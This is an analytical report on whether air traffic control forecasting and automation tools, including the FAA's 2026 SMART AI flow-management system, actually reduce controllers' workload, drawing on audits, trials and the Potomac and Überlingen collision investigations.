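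NATS credits iFACTS with freeing capacity, improving safety, and reducing delays and carbon emissions. Its closest claim about workload is that controllers can now handle more traffic "comfortably and safely", but it offers no controller ratings in support. FlightGlobal described a plan to introduce the software as Swanwick replaced paper strips with electronic ones. As with URET, a simple before-and-after comparison of the centre therefore could not separate the benefit of prediction from the benefit of removing paper.

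Before launch, NATS's chief executive promised that the tools would "increase capacity at the rate our customers need". This is a reasonable aim for a company that has to serve airlines, but it suggests that airlines were expected to benefit most.

### Arrival metering

Metering is the only deployed tool for which there is direct testimony about workload from many centres, and most of it is unfavourable. The FAA began introducing time-based metering in 1996 and upgraded it to Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM) between 2010 and 2013. FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)* explains that the software schedules aircraft from their estimated arrival times, using wind forecasts, flight plans and the desired interval between arrivals. The controller sees a countdown of the delay each aircraft still has to absorb. Avionics Today's *FAA Deploys Next Generation Time Based Air Traffic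 System* (2013) reported that the agency expected 2 per cent less delay in the air.

Two years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA from outside the agency, published *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015), which reported on visits to seven en route centres and seven approach controls. Controllers at six of the seven en route centres said that TBFM increased their workload. The countdown was erratic, and trying to follow it meant more calls to pilots. Controllers who fed several airports might have to space arrivals to one by time and to another by distance. In bad weather, staff switched the system off or ignored its times.

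Controllers at four of the seven approach controls complained that arrivals were bunching up in the last sectors before the runway, where metering should help most. They blamed en route controllers who used TBFM and left too little space between aircraft. The approach controllers, who had no metering tool of their own, then had to turn aircraft off their routes to keep them apart.

Controllers also filed at least 54 safety reports about metering in 2012 and 2013. In two of them, controllers said that switching from spacing aircraft by distance to spacing them by time in heavy traffic had made the work more complex, which led to distraction and a reported loss of separation.

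The auditors interviewed people rather than measuring workload, and they chose some centres because their metering was unusual. The FAA had also spent more than 15 years testing and installing the tools without a national training programme, so part of the extra work may come from poor preparation. The complaint about the countdown is still consistent with NASA's arrival experiment, in which controllers learned to correct for a steady error, because they cannot learn such a correction when the number keeps fluctuating.

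The audit also describes a MITRE estimate that new descent routes at Houston, which metering makes easier to use, would save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel. MITRE's analysts found that TBFM might also be adding delays, but they did not include the cost of any such delays.

The FAA accepted most of the inspector general's recommendations and planned to give every controller a 90-minute online course by the end of 2015. It is unknown whether workload then fell. A summary of the FAA's plans for fiscal 2022 says that the efficiency benefits and trade-offs of using TBFM "are not adequately measured". The system's mission, as stated in FAA's *Maintenance of Time Based Flow Management System* (2018), is to use airport capacity efficiently without lowering safety or increasing controllers' workload, rather than to reduce that workload.

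### Better routes for traffic managers at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre has used machine learning in its flow forecasts since 2018. Traffic managers there can see expected sector counts on a display and test the effect of splitting a sector or closing a military area. The counts depend on the routes airlines file, but aircraft often fly different ones, particularly when military airspace opens and they can take a shorter path.

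Belkoura (2021), in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*, describes a neural network that corrects the filed route up to six hours before the flight arrives. It uses the flight plan, the schedule of military areas and basic facts such as the departure and destination airports. By June 2021 it covered 10 to 15 per cent of the centre's traffic. Belkoura charts the improvement over filed routes for one stream of traffic in 2020, but gives no average and no figure for errors in the sector counts. Traffic collapsed that year because of the pandemic, so controllers may have had more room to offer shortcuts, which would make filed routes less accurate and easier to improve on.

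More accurate routes did not always improve the sector forecast. Belkoura warns that a better predicted path does not guarantee a more accurate sequence of sectors. A predicted path might be closer to the real one for most of the flight and still cross the corner of a sector that the aircraft never enters, which adds one aircraft to that sector's forecast count.

Maastricht therefore added a second model to predict which sectors a flight would cross on paper but skip in practice because of controllers' working habits. If the model wrongly keeps a flight in a sector's count, a traffic manager may act unnecessarily. If it wrongly removes one, the sector will be busier than forecast, which Belkoura considers the more serious mistake. Belkoura's presentation gives no figures on whether overloads became rarer or controllers found the work easier.

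### Short-notice flow measures in Europe

When a sector is forecast to be overloaded, traffic managers in Europe usually delay the departure of flights that would pass through it. They can also wait until the forecast is more certain and then use short-term flow measures, which move only a few flights. According to Avionics Today's *Go with the Flow* (2014), the most common of these measures keeps a flight lower so that it stays out of a crowded sector above.

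*Short Term ATFCM Measures (STAM) validation exercise*, from SESAR JU, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, reports a 2011 trial involving the London, Reims and Maastricht centres and 11 airlines. Nine measures cut delay to 99 minutes, from the 810 that the usual method would have imposed. The saving is large, but nine measures are too small a sample to show how they would work every day.

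A larger live trial ran from 1 to 15 October 2014 across much of Europe's busiest airspace. Choroba and van der Hoorn, both EUROCONTROL staff, report in *Towards a More Harmonised and Wider Use of Short-Term ATFCM Measures (STAM)* that the trial dealt with overloads more efficiently, reduced total delay and left fewer flights with a delayed departure slot. They also list workload, displays and procedures among the problems still to be solved before the measures could be used generally.

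Short-term flow measures are meant to prevent overload, but they replace one automatic delay with a series of individual decisions, each of which someone has to choose, agree with other centres and pass on. Keeping a flight low also puts it in another sector. Later tools should remove some of this work, because they find the overloads and let traffic managers test a measure before applying it. SESAR JU's *Short-term air traffic flow capacity measures help ATM respond to imbalances* describes these tools and reports less delay as their benefit.

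### Whether more capacity means less work

| Tool | Recorded or reported benefit | Evidence on workload |
|---|---|---|
| URET | More direct routes, shorter departure delays | No measurement, but sectors more often had one controller |
| iFACTS | More capacity, less delay | NATS's statement that controllers work "comfortably" |
| Arrival metering | Estimated fuel savings at Houston | Controllers at six of seven centres said it rose |
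| Maastricht route prediction | Predicted routes closer to those flown | None |
| Short-notice flow measures | Less delay, fewer delayed flights | Workload problems still unsolved after the 2014 trial |

Official accounts often treat capacity and workload as nearly the same thing. According to the European ATM Portal (2024), which tracks Europe's modernisation plans, traffic managers are expected to use forecast sector counts to reduce traffic complexity. This is supposed to produce a "streamlined" controller workload, and so more capacity and better safety. Each step is reasonable, but a measured gain in capacity does not confirm that workload changed as expected.

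A sector may accept more aircraft because the tool has reduced the work each aircraft requires. It may also accept more because managers split the sector, added a controller or decided that the old limit was too cautious. Even if the tool is responsible, handling the extra aircraft may use up the time it saved.

Direct routes are better evidence, because controllers tend to offer shortcuts when they have time to spare. The 48 per cent rise in changes of flight plan could therefore mean that URET freed up some of their time. But URET also made each shortcut much easier to enter, with a menu and a click instead of a typed route, so controllers might have given more shortcuts without having any more time. The rise does undermine the claim in AIN's 2006 article that URET reduced workload by reducing the number of changes required. Each change also takes a radio call. At a guess of ten seconds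 each, the extra changes add a small amount of work, less than four hours a day for a whole centre.

A more direct approach is to study radio messages. In *User Request Evaluation Tool and Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications Integration Benefits Assessment*, Rakas, Hansen and colleagues analysed real messages between controllers and pilots in one sector with URET. They estimated how many instructions for avoiding conflicts controllers could give well in advance, and how much sending those instructions as text would reduce radio traffic. Their figures are for hypothetical scenarios, not an observed change, but the method could be applied to a sector before and after a new tool arrives.

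### What else changed, and who kept the score

Nobody introduced these tools under controlled conditions. The FAA planned to give URET to its last ten centres in 2005 and 2006, and in January 2005 it also reduced the vertical separation required at high altitude. This gave aircraft more usable heights, which makes conflicts less frequent whatever software the controller has. The centres that received URET in 2003 and 2004 had better courses and a more reliable version than the first six. Most of them were using it in every sector within five months, while some of the earlier centres had taken much longer. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of teaching people to use it.

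Traffic is just as unstable. Europe had 11.12 million flights in 2025, about 17,000 more than in 2019, according to EUROCONTROL. A comparison across those years would start and end with nearly the same traffic but span a collapse and recovery.

Most of the evaluations also come from organisations with an interest in the result. MITRE both built and reviewed URET, NATS describes its own system, and EUROCONTROL staff reported on Maastricht and the 2014 trial. Their findings can still be right, and some of the least flattering, such as controllers ignoring URET's alerts, come from these insiders, who have access that outsiders lack. But their interest does affect what they choose to measure, and airlines, which pay for much of the system, care about fuel and delay.

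Outside auditors have rarely supplied the missing evidence. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed URET's false and missed alerts in the 1990s in *Air Traffic Control*, but relied on data from the FAA and MITRE without checking it independently. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2014) found that the FAA could not show whether many of its attempts to make controllers more productive had worked, partly because it could not agree on how to measure productivity.

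Recent reviews are mostly about money and schedules. According to AIN (2025), the inspector general's 2025 report on NextGen, the FAA's modernisation programme since 2003, drew on 50 earlier reports. The programme had achieved only about 16 per cent of its expected benefits by the end of 2024, according to *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling*. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate or integrated schedule for the successor programme. The probe's software is also still changing. FAA's *NextGen Final Report 2025* (2025) says that an upgrade that year gave ERAM "powerful new capabilities" in managing trajectories and helping controllers work together, but this does not show how much effort the upgrade saves them.

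## The FAA's SMART system

The FAA is running the largest current test of whether better forecasts reduce controllers' workload. In September 2026 it began using a system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., and seven weeks later it extended the system nationwide. SMART is a flow-management tool used by traffic managers, so it can ease a sector controller's shift only by reducing the number of crowded half-hours and conflicts the controller has to handle.

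### What the FAA bought

According to the FAA's press release *MODERN SKIES* (22 June 2026), the agency gave one contract for two systems to Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a software start-up. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will become the core of the FAA's national command centre, uses flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate where traffic will exceed capacity. SMART is an addition to FMDS that uses the same data to recommend routes and departure times before aircraft leave. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the 12-year contract is worth $875 million, a sum that covers both systems, not just SMART.

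The FAA justifies the purchase by saying that weather, airport capacity and other data sit in separate systems, and that controllers often have to consult numerous screens and spreadsheets. This sounds much more like a traffic manager's job than a sector controller's, so the system would probably save effort most directly for traffic managers.

SMART should also change how the FAA handles storms. Ortutay and Funk (2026) explain in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that the agency now closes large rectangular blocks of airspace, even though storms are ragged and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely use. Planning around a storm's actual shape would cut delays, but it might make some sectors harder to work, because airspace that would have been empty would instead have a line of aircraft in a narrow gap, where conflicts are more frequent. Controllers who used to handle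 the detours around the block would have less to do, so total workload could rise or fall.

### From a forecast to a sector

Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where demand could exceed capacity. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the results and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes these to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Sector controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

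Software that recommends an action is at level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation. SMART's recommendations must pass through three groups of people before they affect traffic, which makes a dangerous error less likely but also gives each recommendation several chances to be delayed or rejected. As a hypothetical example, suppose SMART correctly forecasts 80% of overloads, the specialists and the command centre pass on 90% of those warnings, and local managers accept 70% of what they receive. The FAA would then act on about half of the overloads. The real rates would multiply in the same way, and some of the flights that managers moved would add to the traffic in another sector.

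The staffing data could matter more to controllers than the other data. A fixed aircraft limit stays the same when a centre is short of controllers. If SMART lowers its estimate of how much traffic a short-staffed centre can handle, it could steer flights away on the days when controllers there most need relief.

Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working AI tool like SMART. The Maastricht centre's machine-learning forecasts are the nearest equivalent, but they only correct predicted routes, while SMART also recommends new ones.

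### Seven weeks from first use to national use

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA awards the contract |
| 21 September | SMART starts work on flights at the three main Washington-area airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause it |
| 13 October | House Democrats ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for an audit |
| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres |
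| 13 November | A telecommunications failure stops departures nationwide |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated SMART |

The FAA moved much faster than it had led people to expect. *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026), published just before the launch, reported that national use would come by 2028 and that the phased rollout would let the administration assess the tool. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider deployment. Ninety days from the launch is 20 December, but the FAA expanded the tool nationwide on day 50. It had already added the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami centres before that, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

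In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked what data the FAA will track during the 90 days and which results would count as success. They also asked how much weight controllers and traffic managers should give to a recommendation, whether they can override one after their facility's leadership has accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. Finally, they asked what training staff had received, because several sources had told them that frontline workers heard of the launch a few days beforehand or not at all.

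They asked for answers by 19 October. Ryan reported that the FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address their questions about testing and training.

The request to the GAO covers similar ground. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that it asks the GAO to examine the FAA's safety risk management, identify the performance measures the agency uses to judge SMART, and assess how the agency developed and deployed the system. An audit could establish whether the FAA ever planned to measure workload, but it could not supply measurements that nobody took.

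In their latest letter, the lawmakers again demand evidence of validation, with a deadline of 30 November, and cite reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the pace. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post.

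The ground stop three days after the expansion lasted nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, saying that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The stoppage still weakens any comparison of controllers' work in the weeks before and after 10 November, because the later weeks include the national shutdown and the recovery from it.

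### Thirty flight-hours

The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November. On average, each of them saved 10 minutes and a little under 80 gallons of fuel. The best case the agency has described, a flight from Tampa to Dallas, saved 42 minutes.

That totals 30 flight-hours and about 14,400 gallons of fuel in seven weeks. BigGo Finance values the fuel at roughly $62,000. SMART helped reroute, on average, between three and four flights a day, while the FAA handles more than 45,000 nationwide. Comparing SMART with national traffic would be unfair because it had barely expanded beyond Washington. The right comparison is not obvious, though, because the FAA's total seems to include flights from the added centres, and a flight from Tampa to Dallas goes nowhere near Washington. The share of eligible flights that SMART improved would be a useful figure, but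 calculating it requires a count of eligible flights.

Some of the time saved may have come from shorter waits on the ground, which add no work for en route controllers. A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 750 gallons an hour in cruise, so flying ten minutes less should save it about 125 gallons, but the FAA reports savings of fewer than 80. Another possible explanation is that many of the flights were smaller jets.

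Even if all ten minutes were flying time, the direct saving for controllers would be small. In the earlier worked example, an aircraft takes 20 seconds of a controller's time when it enters a sector and 3 seconds every five minutes after that. Flying ten minutes less might remove one sector crossing and two checks, or 26 seconds. For 180 flights, that is about 78 minutes of work, spread over seven weeks and many controllers. A radio call to reroute a flight already in the air would offset part of that saving.

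This calculation may understate SMART's benefit, since flow management is meant to relieve peaks. In the same example, taking one aircraft out of a sector with 15 lowers the controller's busy time from 0.80 to 0.75 while the peak lasts. If each of the 180 flights would otherwise have entered a nearly full sector, SMART eased up to 180 peaks, which would matter to the controllers who worked them. If the flights only took a shorter way around a storm, SMART may have eased no peaks, or moved traffic into busier sectors. The FAA's figures for minutes and gallons would be the same in all of these cases.

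The published results include no measure of workload, such as controllers' ratings or the number of sectors that went over their limits.

### Who expects relief

Officials and vendors have promised to ease controllers' work since before the FAA awarded the contract. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026), in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, report that in May two of the three firms then working on the project, ASI and the aerospace company Thales, wanted to make controllers' jobs easier by reducing congestion before it occurs. Daleo, in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, also lists less work for controllers among the project's aims. When the FAA announced the contract, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that FMDS and SMART would help by "reducing congestion, easing controller workload, and directly cutting down delays". The agency's workforce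 plan includes a similar promise for the wider redesign of the airspace.

The FAA's one-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, instead emphasizes the goal of "zero delays at the start of the day". The FAA also wants to support growth across the industry, make the most of existing capacity, and create room for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft. It says that SMART helps controllers keep aircraft apart, but does not promise to reduce their workload.

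Those two aims conflict once the peaks have gone. In the example sector, with 18 aircraft in one hour and 9 in the next, the controller is busy 0.97 of the time in the first hour and 0.49 in the second, an average of 0.73. If SMART spreads the same traffic evenly, the sector has 13.5 aircraft in each hour and the controller is busy 0.72 of the time. This removes the overload but hardly changes the total work. If airlines then add flights until the sector holds a steady 15 aircraft, the controller is busy 0.80 of the time in both hours, which is about 9 per cent more work than before SMART and leaves no quiet hour in which to recover. A controller might still prefer this to an hour at 0.97, but the shift is not obviously lighter.

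BigGo Finance reports that the controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or implementation of SMART. The House Democrats who wrote to the GAO made the same complaint about frontline safety staff generally. Consulting controllers matters for the forecasts as well as for goodwill, because they know which sectors become difficult at 12 aircraft and which are comfortable at 18.

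Other critics worry about the AI. The October letters mention hallucination, in which an AI model presents invented information as fact, and automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's recommendation, especially when overworked. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to verify the software's output before it reaches controllers.

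Specialists and local managers are the most exposed to automation bias, since they see SMART's recommendations. If they accept a bad one without scrutiny, the likely result is an unnecessary delay or a sector that is fuller than planned. A controller would still be watching the aircraft and keeping them apart. But an unexpectedly full sector is the kind of overload SMART is meant to prevent, so the critics' concern applies to workload even if it is exaggerated as a concern about collisions.

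SMART's defenders mostly answer critics by saying that humans remain in charge. Buckendorf, ASI's chief executive, told NPR that the software does the computation and the human operator decides. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had called on the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched, said that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). He still signed the letter a week later, and asked for independently verified testing and feedback from controllers.

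The chief executives of Delta and American have backed SMART, though airlines had warned that an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations. Airlines want fewer delays and lower fuel use, and SMART could help with both without reducing controllers' workload.

### An evaluation that would settle it

The obvious way to evaluate SMART was to switch it on at a few centres at a time, in random order, and compare them with centres still waiting. National trends in weather, hiring and traffic would have affected both groups. The expansion of 10 November left no centres waiting, so centres with and without SMART can be compared only for the few weeks in which both existed. The FAA could still create a comparison group by suspending SMART at randomly chosen centres for a month each.

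Comparing a centre that uses SMART with a neighbour that doesn't would give the wrong answer, though, because SMART moves traffic between them. Suppose each has 100 overloaded quarter-hours a month, and SMART shifts ten of these from one to the other. The counts become 90 and 110, so the comparison would show 20 fewer overloads with SMART, although the total has not changed. The FAA would need to suspend SMART across whole regions and count the overloads in all the sectors involved.

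A cheaper test is possible because SMART only makes recommendations. For a few months, the specialists would prepare every recommendation as usual, and the command centre would withhold a random half of those meant to relieve a crowded sector. Local traffic managers would still get their ordinary alerts, so controllers in those sectors would be no worse off than before September. The withheld cases would also provide a record of what happens when nobody acts on a forecast, which flow management normally lacks.

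Researchers would then ask the controllers in those sectors to rate their workload during the forecast peak. The number of peaks needed in each group is roughly:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is how much ratings typically vary from one peak to another, δ is the difference the researchers hope to detect, and 2.8 gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test. In the FAA simulation that Pang and colleagues cite, one extra aircraft raised ratings by about 0.3 points. Assuming, as a guess, that σ is about one point, detecting a difference of that size takes about 175 peaks in each group, which is feasible within months.

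Averaging ratings from every sector in the country would be far less efficient. If SMART relieved one peak in ten by one aircraft, the average rating would fall by only 0.03 points, and the researchers would need about 17,400 peaks in each group to detect the change. An unchanged national average would therefore be poor evidence that SMART had failed.

The analysis should include the recommendations that local managers rejected. Managers probably reject the ones they expect to help least, so leaving those out would make SMART look more effective than it is. The rejections are also worth studying separately, along with the manager's reason and the traffic that followed. If a manager rejects a warning and the sector stays within its limit, the warning was probably false, and reading it added to someone's workload. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA records such decisions in its National Traffic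 Management Log. If it does, the agency could begin this part of the evaluation with those records.

Measuring the effect on overtime requires the staggered design, because managers draw up schedules for weeks at a time and relieving one peak will not change them. The FAA's record hiring and new scheduling procedures could also distort overtime more easily than the other measures, so only a comparison of centres with and without the system would reveal much about the software's effect.

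Workload ratings will be the hardest data to get. Controllers would have to give them during their busiest periods, and the ratings would concern a tool their union says it had no part in designing. The FAA has also just lowered its staffing target, so some controllers might suspect that it would use low ratings to justify further cuts. The union would probably want the ratings to be anonymous and held by an outside body. The FAA would also have to keep its sector limits fixed during the test or record every change, since raising a limit from 15 aircraft to 16 halfway through could hide any relief SMART provided.

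## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators can use recordings of radar, radio and telephone lines to reconstruct a few minutes of a controller's work almost second by second, including which warnings appeared and what the controller was doing at the time. But they examine only cases that went wrong. Suppose controllers overlook 1,000 conflicts and an alert points out 990 of them in time. Investigators would study the worst of the other ten, where the alert came too late or had no effect. A useless alert would lead to the same kind of report, only more often. Accident reports are therefore a poor guide to how often a tool prevents trouble, or to its average effect on workload.

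### One controller, two jobs

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The FAA launched SMART in the same airspace 20 months later.

In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, puts most of the blame on the FAA. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the danger. The NTSB also blames the system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, and lists workload in the tower as a further cause.

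The tower has a local controller, who handles take-offs and landings, and a helicopter controller. Under its procedures, different people should normally do these jobs from 10 a.m. to 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but supervisors may combine them. On the day of the accident, a Wednesday, the jobs were separate for only about an hour and 20 minutes. Three qualified controllers were on a break when the aircraft collided, and the NTSB concludes that a lack of staff was not the reason for combining the jobs. It could not determine the reason because the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to record it.

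| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller spent 49 per cent of the last 18 minutes speaking or listening on the radio, and 60 per cent of the last two minutes. He also had to watch the runways, check the radar display and plan, so he presumably had well under 40 per cent of his time free.

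The controller's experience of the workload is harder to establish. He told investigators that he was "starting to become a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, and that the work eased when one or two helicopters left. The NTSB infers that he probably felt overwhelmed again when the aircraft count reached 12, but he also said he thought his workload was falling at about the time of the collision. Inferring workload from task load is plausible, though investigators who know the outcome may find overload more readily.

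The controller rated the complexity of the traffic 3 or 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, his assistant rated it 4, and the supervisor rated it 2. The supervisor remembered the tower handling one helicopter at a time, but the recordings show three to five. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break. The union agreement that limits controllers to two hours at a stretch does not cover supervisors, and the NTSB wants the FAA to set a limit for them too.

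Splitting the jobs would have left the local controller with seven aircraft and given five to a colleague. The NTSB concludes only that the helicopter "might" then have received a better and earlier warning about the jet. Some of the tower's controllers said they preferred the combined job when there were few helicopters, because they didn't have to coordinate with each other.

### Twenty-six seconds of warning

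About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, one of five airliners approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked to stay clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The NTSB thinks the pilot was looking at another aircraft's lights. The controller then turned to a departure, other arrivals and two more helicopters.

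The tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before impact, with a tone and a flashing "CA" beside both aircraft on the radar display. Six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the pilots pressed the microphone button for 0.8 seconds during the second transmission, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot again said that he had an aircraft in sight.

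Six seconds is quick compared with the results of a study the NTSB cites, in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to notice abnormal events, depending on the event. But the controller remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted him. His choice of words mattered more. FAA rules call for a safety alert that gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a turn or a change of altitude. He asked a question instead, which according to the NTSB took less mental effort than composing such an alert under time pressure. If so, the warning came when he had the least attention available to act on it.

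He also had little reason to treat this alert differently from the others. The NTSB counted five alerts in the last 18 minutes. Controllers at the tower said they often got them for aircraft that were already moving away from each other, which fits an earlier estimate that 44 per cent of conflict alerts near airports are nuisance alerts. The software uses three methods to detect conflicts, but the alert looks and sounds the same whichever one triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is. The NTSB recommends that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and then train controllers to use the improved system.

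The alert began when the aircraft were roughly a mile and a half apart and closing at about 200 knots. A longer look-ahead time would have triggered it earlier, but would presumably also have produced many more alerts about crossings that ended safely, because helicopters on this route regularly passed close to arriving jets.

The pilots also had, or could have had, warning systems. Aircraft in busy airspace must generally broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows the traffic to the pilots. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the NTSB estimated the jet's crew would have had about a minute's warning if both aircraft had carried the right equipment.

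| Warning | Time before impact | Why it did not prevent the collision |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In on the jet | About 60 seconds | The jet did not have it, and the helicopter was not broadcasting |
| Traffic app on the helicopter crew's tablets | 48 seconds | Army pilots rarely watched the tablets on these routes and could not have heard the alert |
| ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system, on the jet | About 27 seconds | The jet did not have it |
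| Conflict alert in the tower | 26 seconds | The controller's instruction did not reach the helicopter crew in full |
| The jet's existing collision-avoidance system | 19 seconds | It announced "traffic" but gives no instructions to climb or descend at such low heights |

In the NTSB's simulations, letting ACAS Xa give instructions at lower heights would have cut the risk of this collision by more than 90 per cent. Better cockpit warnings have an advantage over a more sensitive alert in the tower because they would not give the controller another display to watch.

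### Metering that nobody switched on

Flight 5342 was crossing the helicopter route because arrivals were too close together. The tower had asked approach control for 4 nautical miles between arrivals, to leave room for departures. Nine of the 16 arrivals in the half-hour before the collision were closer than that, including flight 5342 and the one ahead of it. To make a gap, the controller asked flight 5342 to switch to another runway, whose approach path crosses the route.

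Metering is meant to provide such gaps. The approach control had the software for at least ten years and trained its controllers to use it, but the FAA never activated it, citing "budget constraints and other program priorities". The NTSB concludes that metering would reduce controllers' workload by making the flow of traffic steadier, and recommends its full use at the approach control and its towers. The FAA began partial use in October 2025 and expected to complete the work by March 2026.

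The NTSB based its conclusion on reasoning and testimony, including an airline's experience at other airports, rather than on measured workload. The conclusion seems to contradict the 2015 audit, in which en route controllers complained that metering added to their work. Both could be true, since the controllers who do most of the spacing are not the ones who benefit from it. But approach controllers in that audit also complained of bunched arrivals, so metering may not produce steadier spacing at Reagan National.

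Part of the problem could have been fixed without a forecast. In 2023 the approach control asked to cut the airport's good-weather limit from 36 arrivals an hour to 32 when aircraft were landing to the north. The tower's operations manager said district managers had called the request "too political". The FAA cut the limit to 30 after the accident. A forecast of 34 arrivals would not have alerted a traffic manager under the old limit, because it was below 36. The NTSB also wants limits on flights in each half-hour, because airlines were bunching their flights around the turn of the hour.

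Traffic counts also misrepresented the tower's work. Its manager wrote in a 2018 memo that a change in counting rules had cut its recorded helicopter traffic by 70 per cent, although actual traffic had stayed the same. The FAA lowered the tower's grade that year, which reduced the pay it could offer, and a former operations manager said experienced controllers left. The NTSB could not link the downgrade directly to the accident.

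### The ALERT Act

Congress responded with two competing bills. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which focuses on how aircraft broadcast and receive location data. According to CBS News, it failed by one vote in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House preferred its own bill, the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026*, or ALERT Act, which covers collision-avoidance technology, helicopter route safety, air traffic control procedures and military flights. Its first substantive section deals with the height below which ACAS Xa gives no instructions.

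The NTSB said in February that the ALERT Act fell short. The House passed a version of it by 396 votes to 10 on 15 April, according to AEA's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*, and then negotiated with the Senate. In November the two sides agreed in principle on ADS-B In, CBS News reported in *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The NTSB had been recommending ADS-B In since 2008.

On 7 December 2026, committee leaders from both chambers announced a compromise that would require military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace to carry systems that help pilots locate other aircraft, except on high-security missions. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that lawmakers expected to include it in a year-end package, with a vote likely that week. Blair (2026), in *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane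 crash*, gives 2031 as the deadline for ADS-B In. Neither bill had become law by 7 December. The effect on controllers is uncertain, because pilots who can see nearby traffic may need fewer warnings from the tower but may also ask more questions.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

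The Zurich centre, which the Swiss company Skyguide runs, was controlling both aircraft. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, a practice Skyguide's managers had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations. At one he was responsible for the two aircraft that collided, and at the other he was guiding a late arrival to a nearby airport.

Maintenance on the radar system that night had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. An audible warning still sounded about half a minute before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. Maintenance had also disabled the main telephone lines. Controllers at Karlsruhe in Germany, whose own alert was working, saw the conflict and repeatedly called Zurich but could not get through.

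The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before impact and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued a climb instruction to the Tupolev's crew and a descent instruction to the Boeing's. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller's display did not show the systems' instructions, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU recommended sending them to controllers. A similar problem arose in NASA's arrival experiment, where software that lacked data on controllers' instructions to pilots made the controllers' work harder.

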